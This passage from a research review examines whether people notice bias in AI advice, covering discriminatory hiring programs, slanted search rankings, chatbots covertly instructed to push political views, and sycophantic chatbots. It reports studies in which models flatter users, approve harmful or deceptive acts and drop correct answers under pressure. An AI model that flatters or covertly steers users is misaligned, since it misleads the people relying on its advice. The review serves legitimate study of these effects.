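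People who changed the scores more were more likely to report the bias. They may have noticed it while checking the scores, or changed the scores because they had already noticed it. People with a more negative attitude towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. Reviewers who share the prejudice in their firm's software may therefore be the least likely to catch it.

Participants in this experiment did better than those in Wilson and colleagues' study, who on average did not correct a moderate bias at all. But this experiment's task was easier because the handicap was a visible number, it recurred on the same screen and in a second round, and participants could undo it by moving a slider. To notice such a handicap, recruiters who open one application at a time would have to remember what score a similar candidate received last week.

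### Overseers who know that the program may discriminate

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit decisions, to allow effective human oversight. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, including risks to people's fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it when necessary. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

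The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this kind of oversight in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Most worked for companies with more than 50 employees, and 55% often used decision-support software.

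The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, then played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers used these results as measures of how well the applicants would do a job and repay a loan, and trained programs to predict the results from the applicants' personal details. The "fair" programs used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

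Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had a fair program and 477 had a generic one. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had returned more money.

The experiment tested whether people would discount advice that they knew could be discriminatory, not whether they could discover the discrimination themselves. The instructions warned people with the generic program that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also saw how much weight the program gave each fact about an applicant and whether that fact counted for or against the applicant.

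Gaudeul and colleagues found that grades from the generic program influenced people's choices about as much as grades from the fair one. Without a program, professionals favoured women over comparable men. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it became a preference for men. The generic program also swayed choices against Italians, and the fair program did not remove the bias by nationality.

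However, people didn't rely much on either program. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. If people were slightly more cautious about the generic program, that would therefore have been hard to detect. A discriminatory program can change who gets chosen even when people mostly decide for themselves.

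The participants also had a financial reason to follow the program. Whichever version they used, most would have earned more by accepting all of its recommendations than they did with their own choices, and they earned nothing extra for treating applicants equally. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software.

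EU Policy Lab (2025), a team at the Joint Research Centre, reasonably concludes from its results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The overseers had much of what Article 14 requires, including information about the program's limitations and complete freedom to overrule it, but they lacked a clear instruction to prevent discrimination and a rule for doing so. These results are more informative than those of the parole experiment, whose program was not really biased.

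Overseers can also add their own bias. Before making any choices, participants stated which types of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their decisions about equally whether they had the fair program, the generic one or none. A company that replaces a discriminatory program with a fair one would therefore still have to monitor how its staff use the recommendations.

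### Do people see the skew in the training data?

Some developers describe the data their systems learned from, and users might look there for signs of bias. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested this in three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw a prototype that reads emotions from faces and sample pictures from its training data.

In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly black. The second used data that left out a racial group, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. The third compared five sets of pictures. In two sets, race was correlated with emotion, in opposite directions. One set had only white faces, one had only black faces, and in the last, race was unrelated to emotion.

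The researchers asked participants whether the system treated all racial groups equally. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most people in all three experiments indicated that they noticed no bias. Sundar was surprised that they missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face".

To recognise the bias, though, participants had to notice the pattern in the pictures and also realise that a program trained on happy white faces and sad black ones may learn to use race as a sign of emotion. Someone who saw the pattern but didn't know how such programs learn could still think the system treated everyone equally. The results show that publishing training data is a poor way to alert lay people to bias, but they don't show which of these two steps people missed.

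The third experiment included equal numbers of black and white people, which allowed a comparison between them. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, mainly when all the unhappy faces were black, which cast their group in a bad light. Perhaps they looked more closely at pictures of their own group, or knew the stereotype better. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

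People noticed bias much more readily when they saw the system make mistakes. Chen and Sundar's *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* describes an earlier experiment in which some participants saw how the system classified the emotions of two black and two white people. In the biased version, it was right about both white people and wrong about both black people. Penn State reports that participants who perceived this bias trusted the system less, but did not want to use it any less in future.

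Few real systems make errors that divide so cleanly by race. Suppose a system misreads 20% of white faces and 30% of black faces. A user who checks two of each would see the experiment's pattern, with both black faces misread and both white faces read correctly, only about 6% of the time (0.3² × 0.8²). About 2% of the time, she would see the opposite pattern and might conclude that the system was biased against white people.

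### Why an algorithm's decisions seem fairer

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that participants were less likely to see bias in an unequal outcome when it came from an algorithm than when the same outcome came from a person. Bonezzi and Ostinelli attribute this to a belief that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone without considering who they are, while a human decision-maker may be prejudiced.

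The belief is partly correct, because a simple program applies its rules more consistently than a tired or prejudiced manager. But a consistently applied rule can still disadvantage a group, as happened with the loan model that used applicants' colleges. A person who thinks that equal rules guarantee fair results has no reason to compare results between groups.

Later findings are mostly similar. *For Me or Against Me?* summarises studies in which people expected less discrimination from algorithms than from humans and felt less outrage when it happened. In its own research, people who received an unfavourable decision themselves thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, if it came from an AI. This may make bias harder to detect outside the laboratory, because a rejected applicant who considers the decision fair is unlikely to complain or ask how others fared.

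*Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* also describes research in which people were less angry about sexist hiring decisions when an algorithm was responsible. This doesn't show that they were less likely to notice the sexism. They may have recognised it equally well in both cases but blamed the algorithm less because it has no intentions.

The effect does not appear everywhere. *Artificial fairness?* found that people considered a police officer's decision about equally unbiased whether an algorithm or a human had guided it (p = 0.242). Its participants judged police decisions rather than a gap between groups, so the study does not directly replicate Bonezzi and Ostinelli's work. The decision's outcome influenced participants much more than the source of the advice did, and they saw less bias in successful decisions. If people judge bias by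 outcomes, a program that is right about most people could seem fair even if most of its mistakes fell on one group.

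## Do people notice when a search engine or chatbot leans politically?

Political advice often has no right answer to measure a slant against, so researchers make a search engine or chatbot favour a side they have chosen. They randomly assign people to use the slanted version, a balanced version or none at all, then compare the groups' opinions.

### Search results in a favourable order

A search engine can favour a candidate without hiding any results, because most people read only the first few. Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested how much this matters in five experiments. In four of them, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, candidates in a past Australian election. Most participants knew little about either candidate. They said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates with a mock search engine, and then chose again.

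All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a mixed order. In some experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant by moving one result that favoured the other candidate up to third or fourth place.

| Experiment | People with slanted results | Chose the favoured candidate, before | After | Showed awareness of the slant |
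|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no disguise | 68 | 46% | 68% | 25% |
| 2, fourth result swapped | 68 | 44% | 72% | 15% |
| 3, third result swapped | 68 | 44% | 60% | 0% |
| 4, third result swapped, national sample | 1,400 | 50% | 69% | 8.6% |

Epstein and Robertson report the shift as the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate, which sounds larger than the change in vote share. In the fourth experiment, those votes rose from 701 to 961, an increase of 37.1%, but the favoured candidate's share of the vote rose by 19 percentage points. That is still a big effect for a few minutes of searching. By the end, 70% of people whose results favoured Gillard chose her, compared with 33% of those whose results favoured Abbott.

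These people had no stake in the election and no other source of information. The fifth experiment was more realistic, with 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. They knew the candidates well, and votes for the candidate favoured by the rankings rose by just 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson report that the figure becomes 19.8% without the 56 people who reacted against the rankings. But leaving out people who moved away from the favoured candidate would raise almost any average, so 10.6% is the figure to use.

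In India, only 0.5% of participants showed awareness of the slant. All these awareness figures are minimums, though, because Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware only if they said something about the search results had bothered them and then wrote something that pointed to bias. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues acknowledge in a later replication, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), that this probably misses some people. A voter who saw that the results favoured Gillard and didn't mind would count as unaware. The researchers avoided asking about bias directly because a leading question prompts people to report bias they had not noticed.

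That replication used the 2015 British election, and votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tried the method on three other topics, with people who had no strong opinions about them. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas), and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The bias in the artificial intelligence results was not disguised, and 38.2% of people noticed it. Only 8.1% noticed the bias in the British replication, although those results also seem to have been ordered by slant, without disguise. The share of people who notice therefore depends a good deal on the topic or the sample.

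*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports another replication, with a rise of 44.1%, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* is the 13th study in the series. Epstein's research group produced all of these studies, so a replication by outsiders would now be more useful than another by the group.

### Did noticing the slant make people follow it more?

In Epstein and Robertson's fourth experiment, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among participants who showed awareness of the bias and by 36.3% among the rest. They suggest that people trust the order of search results so much that they take a visible slant as confirmation that the favoured candidate is better.

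The counts behind these percentages are less striking. The published confidence intervals imply that about 60 of the 120 aware participants backed the favoured candidate before searching and about 87 did afterwards, a rise from 50% to 73%. Among the other 1,280, the share rose from 50% to 68%. With only 120 aware participants, chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups.

The gap was larger in the British replication (67.9% compared with 36.8%) and statistically significant. But by the same reasoning, the first figure comes from only about 28 votes rising to 47. The people who noticed may also have differed from the others in relevant ways. For example, they clicked more on lower-ranked results, so they were probably reading more attentively. The search experiments are decent evidence that noticing did not protect people much, but weak evidence that it made things worse.

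### A writing assistant with an opinion

A writing assistant's slant can appear in the words it suggests for the user's own text. In an online experiment for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. For the others, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key.

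For one group, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media was good for society, and for another group, why it was bad. Independent judges read a sample of the model's complete sentences and found that 86% supported the intended side.

On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. Even so, those whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

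Jakesch and colleagues then asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". When the suggestions matched people's own opinions, only 10% noticed an imbalance. When the suggestions contradicted their opinions, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only 34% of the people whose opinions matched the suggestions, and about 20% of the others, thought the assistant had affected their argument.

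The question about balance combines two judgments, and someone could find a suggestion one-sided but reasonable. Nobody worked with a balanced assistant, so the 10% and 30% can't be compared with a rate of false alarms. The researchers also sorted people by the views they remembered holding before the task. The assistant had slightly shifted those memories, so some of the people it persuaded will have been counted as having agreed with it all along.

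### The same experiment with warnings

Jakesch also worked on a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some used an AI assistant that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and it had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggestions. So neither new arguments, which the list also supplied, nor copying the assistant's words can fully explain the effect.

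To avoid relying on people's memories of their earlier opinions, the second experiment measured those opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not shift.

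Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had an AI assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Dolan reports that most users completely denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues had expected people to resist the bias once they knew about it. They warned some participants before the task and told others about the bias immediately after it, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

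How far this result applies to other warnings depends on the wording, which press accounts describe differently. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, whereas Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People who are told only that a tool may be biased don't know which way to adjust. A warning given afterwards is even harder to act on, because people then have to work out what they would have thought without the assistant.

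### Recognising a partisan chatbot

People talking with a chatbot can question its advice and ask for the other side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) let 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk freely with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers didn't tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

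In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats moved towards their chatbot's side, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans moved left with the liberal chatbot but no further right with the conservative one, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot moved participants from both parties to the right, but the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one.

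The neutral chatbot had itself moved people in both parties toward liberal views on those topics, even though it had refused to take a side on 76% of the questions in a standard political test.

In the other task, people played a mayor dividing money between four services, and revised their plan after the chatbot commented on it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

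The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly in what they emphasised. The conservative one talked about "the safety of our citizens" and the liberal one about a more equitable society. This kind of slant is hard to see in a single conversation because each point is reasonable and the bias lies in which points get less attention.

Afterwards, Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. Among those who used a slanted chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". This share is far higher than in the search experiments, but the question prompted people to consider bias, and about half would have said yes if everyone had guessed. Fisher and colleagues excluded answers about the neutral chatbot because they were interested only in missed bias, not false alarms.

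Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised the bias were not influenced significantly less than people who did not. This is the study's most quoted finding on the subject, but the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave moderate protection. Only 51 Democrats recognised it, or about 25 for each slanted chatbot. With groups of that size, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least around 0.8 standard deviations, which is four times the effect that Jakesch and colleagues' assistant had on opinions. Fisher and colleagues say the result may reflect a lack of statistical power.

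Knowing about AI may also help. Among Democrats discussing conservative topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions differently from the others (p = 0.01). Two of the budget comparisons showed a similar pattern but were not significant at the usual level, and the rest showed nothing clear. With about a dozen comparisons, one significant result would not be surprising even if knowledge of AI made no difference.

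It is also unclear whether Fisher and colleagues' method can show that knowledge of AI protects people from a chatbot's bias, because they describe adding that knowledge to their model as a control variable. Suppose the liberal chatbot moves most people two points left and the conservative one moves them two points right, while people who know about AI move only one point each way. The average movement is zero in both groups, so a simple control variable would show no effect, even though knowledge halved the chatbots' influence. The control variable could also show an effect if people who know about AI drifted left whichever chatbot they used. To test for protection, the researchers would have to compare the effect of knowledge under each chatbot separately. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so even a clear result would not show that lessons about AI would protect people.

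### People mostly notice a slant against their own side

Jakesch and colleagues' participants were three times as likely to notice an imbalance when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. One reason may be that people have counterarguments ready for claims they reject but not for claims they accept. Someone who likes social media might accept a suggestion that it brings communities together without wondering why no suggestion mentions bullying. If so, bias is hardest to notice when it does least to change a person's mind, though it may still make their views more extreme. A chatbot that agrees with each user would then be especially hard to suspect.

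*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) cites Messer (2025), who found that people accept and rely on generative AI more when they think its politics match their own.

What people have heard about a chatbot can also affect whether they say it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about economics. Among those told nothing about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it leaned against their party. The Republicans may have been right, since several studies have found that chatbots lean left on American politics. But even if they were, they may have been repeating what they had heard from politicians such as Donald Trump, who has often called AI "woke", rather than reporting something they had noticed in the conversation.

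To settle such questions, researchers need to know how often members of each party see bias in answers that both parties would call fair if they didn't know the source. If 30% of people also objected to balanced suggestions that included a point against their view, the 30% in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment would reflect disagreement rather than detection of bias.

### Why noticing and being influenced can come apart

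In the dot-guessing experiment, someone who knew that the algorithm's estimates were always too low could correct them by adding something, but there is no similar adjustment for a slanted argument. Suppose a voter reads five good arguments for rent control and realises that the chatbot favours it, which doesn't make the arguments any worse. To correct for the slant, she would have to think of the best arguments against rent control, which she won't know if she went to the chatbot to learn about the subject. She could refuse to change her mind, but then she would also ignore whatever the chatbot got right.

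Writing with a biased assistant can also change people's opinions in other ways. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. She stresses that the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Any of them could apply to people even if they don't think the assistant is impartial. Timing also matters, because someone who notices the slant only in the last paragraph has already written the others.

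A questionnaire after the task can show that people are willing to call the advice biased, but not when they noticed the bias or whether they would have thought of it without being asked. It is also a poor way to find out whether noticing bias protects people from being persuaded, because persuasion can change their answers. People see less bias in views they share, so someone the chatbot has persuaded may report less bias.

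Suppose a slanted chatbot persuades 50 of 100 people, and noticing the bias doesn't affect whether someone is persuaded. Afterwards, 10% of the persuaded people and 30% of the others call the chatbot biased.

| | Called it biased | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 5 | 45 |
| Not persuaded | 15 | 35 |
| Share persuaded | 25% | 56% |

The people who reported bias seem to have been well protected against persuasion, but they reported bias because they had not been persuaded. The opposite error can occur if attentive people both notice more bias and take in more of the arguments. Noticing will then look useless or even harmful when it actually helps a little. This could explain the odd result in the search experiments.

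Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing at random whom to tell that the advice is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read a general notice that AI systems can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party, and some of these also saw facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party's opponents.

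| Information before the conversation | Average drop in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data leans against your party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The general notice had no measurable effect, much like the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. Alerts that named the favoured candidate also weakened the effect of Epstein and colleagues' search rankings. People seem to need to know which way the advice leans before they resist it. However, the wording may not be the only reason the results differ, because writing with an assistant is a different task from arguing with a chatbot.

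DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, however, were told about a bias rather than detecting one themselves. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, and both groups then resisted the same model with the same instructions. Those who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. They were also less likely to give up beliefs that economists consider mistaken. Of this group, 22.1% gave up their belief completely or switched to the opposite statement, compared with 34.4% of people who had read no message.

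## Do people notice when a chatbot tells them what they want to hear?

People mostly notice a political slant when it goes against their own views. A sycophantic chatbot rarely goes against the user, so anyone who judges its advice by her own opinion will find little wrong with it. Take the crowd of 2,000 people again, and suppose an adviser always moves 80% of the way from the true number to the user's first guess. A user who guesses 2,300 is off by 300, but the adviser tells her 2,240, which is only 60 from her guess. A user who guesses 1,200 is off by 800, but the adviser tells her 1,360, which is only 160 from her guess. A more sycophantic adviser would shrink both gaps, so users who trust advice that fits their own estimate will trust the most sycophantic adviser most.

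Agreement from a frank adviser is a good reason to be more confident. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the right in a quarrel. A frank friend would side with her 80% of the time if she is right and 30% of the time if she is wrong, so the friend's support raises the chance to 73%. A chatbot that would side with her 95% of the time if she is right and 90% of the time if she is wrong raises it only to 51%. But the two replies read much the same, and if she takes the chatbot to be as frank as the friend, she will put the chance at 73% instead of 51%.

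The bias shows when the same chatbot answers both sides of a quarrel, but in real life each side sees only its own answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 conflicts, each described once from either side. Without special instructions, the model told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts. That share rose to 63% when the model was instructed to put agreement first. In some conflicts neither side is at fault, and even when instructed to put accuracy first, the model cleared both sides in 19% of the conflicts.

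### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted how often replies from 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, approved of what the user had done or planned to do, and compared this with how often human replies did.

| Messages | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
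|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | – | 47% |

The difference in the first row is 48 percentage points, though Cheng and colleagues write it as 48%. The Decoder reports that the models were between 38 and 55 points above the human rate, so on average they approved more than twice as often as people did. The rates count only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved. A typical model gave such replies to about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

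In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas in which Reddit users had blamed the person who posted, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. Afterwards, all participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

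| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | First imagined study | Second imagined study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Of the people who had read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the dilemma, compared with 75% of the others. People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the approving chatbot 6 to 9% more.

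Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants in the second experiment rated the approving and disapproving versions of the adviser as equally objective. They probably did not hold the approval against the adviser. The paper also suggests that they could not tell when an AI was too agreeable, but the question about objectivity does not fully support that. A reply that blames the user takes a side as much as one that defends him, so a careful reader could find both equally objective. Each participant also read only one reply and had nothing to compare it with.

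The models rarely told users outright that they were right, which probably made the flattery easy to miss, even for someone looking for it. One user had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. When he asked about this, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

People who rated the adviser as more objective were also swayed more, but they gave this rating after reading the reply, so being persuaded may have raised it. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

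No group in these experiments received a neutral reply, because participants often read attempts at neutrality as approval. The differences between the groups may therefore come from the approving chatbot making people surer of themselves, the disapproving one making them humbler, or both.

### Which chatbot do people call biased?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, in which participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One chatbot was told to validate the participant's view, another to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives, and a third had no special instructions. A control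 group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Yet people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both took their direction from the participant's opinion, so someone who was good at detecting a slant should have been suspicious of both. People seem to have treated disagreement itself as the sign of bias, as the users of Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant did to a lesser degree. That rule misses every sycophantic chatbot and raises a false alarm about any adviser that gives a fair account of the other side. (Rathje and colleagues' paper had not been through peer review when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.)

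In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared agreeable chatbots that supplied facts supporting the participant's view with ones that only validated it. The one-sided facts mainly made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who has learned to ignore compliments would therefore still be exposed to the one-sided facts that shift attitudes.

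Naveed and Fain's participants also gave their worst ratings to the least sycophantic chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, an ordinary version, and two more sycophantic ones. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. At the end, the accuracy-first version still had the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. But participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.73 compared with 4.26 on a five-point scale), and they did not rate the ordinary version significantly differently from the two more sycophantic ones.

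The participants couldn't see those accuracy scores, and their topics had no right answers, so they did not knowingly choose a less reliable adviser. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its opinions, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Even so, their trust did not reflect that one version would change nearly any answer under pressure.

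### Agreement that people notice and do not mind

People can tell that a chatbot agrees with them, if researchers ask. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Maier and colleagues wanted a fairer human comparison than Cheng and colleagues', whose human answers came largely from Reddit, where users are expected to be argumentative. (Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also held against judgments by other online participants.)

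| | ChatGPT | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the adviser approved of the user's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Sycophancy, as users rated it (1–7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Trustworthiness, as users rated it (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Users' ratings of sycophancy differed in the same direction as the transcripts, so users had noticed the agreement. But the four questions behind the rating were only about whether the adviser had agreed with users' first opinion, reassured them, contradicted them or disagreed with them, so a frank adviser would also score high with a user whose plan was sensible. Nobody asked participants whether the adviser had agreed too much. Participants also seem to have regarded agreement as a good sign. The more an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, whether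 it was human or not.

We can't conclude from these figures that people trusted ChatGPT because it agreed with them. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65, and it gave facts and reasons more often. Among its users, the correlation between perceived sycophancy and trust was only 0.22, so perceived sycophancy accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust.

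The donations did not differ significantly, but the figures are consistent with ChatGPT having lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by about £1, compared with no advice. Equal donations would also be no evidence that the advice was impartial, because an adviser that approves of whatever the user plans would leave most donations unchanged too.

When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversations with users averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated each user's perspective. A user who read a suggestion of about £37 would have found it reasonable, and could not have known what the model would have answered on its own.

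### Trying both kinds of chatbot

Noticing should be easier for someone who has used both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to find errors in two small machine-learning programs, with a different chatbot for each. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them, but Bo and colleagues designed the two to respond similarly when a student's question contained no mistake.

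Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot, compared with 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet 71% said in interviews that they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and students rated both equally helpful and reliable on average. They even had some feedback, because they could display their program's performance. But each chatbot came with a different program, so a student who did badly could blame a harder task. The 71% is also a rough figure, because it comes from 24 students at one university. The study is still the most direct evidence here that people can miss sycophancy while it is harming their work.

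A much larger experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten tasks from a pool of 30 that included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

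The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that did not, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. But people who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their first leaning on average, and the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Their decisions were also more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot raised enough points people had not considered to outweigh its flattery. The more sycophantic version weakened this benefit, though it did not leave people significantly further apart than deciding alone did.

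This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. People also have less of their self-image at stake in a share-price forecast than in a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found that models with special instructions affected political attitudes, but standard models did not.

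Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They may have noticed the flattery, or only that they were learning less. This result and Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that people like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide and don't want more. Too much flattery can become obvious, as it did with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The ordinary level is harder to notice because people are used to it.

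### Knowing the tendency and missing it in one's own conversation

Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Stanford that users know that models flatter, but not that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Conlon and Schwardmann's data fit the idea that general knowledge is little help. Some of their participants named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI tools, and the chatbots' effect on these people's choices was not significantly different. But a person can know the tendency, recognise it in her own conversation and still be influenced, or know it and never think of it at the time. To separate these cases, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a sycophantic or a frank chatbot and ask about chatbots in general as well as the one they had just used. Other people should then read the same conversations. The results might look like this:

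| Share who say that the chatbot agrees too much | Sycophantic chatbot | Frank chatbot |
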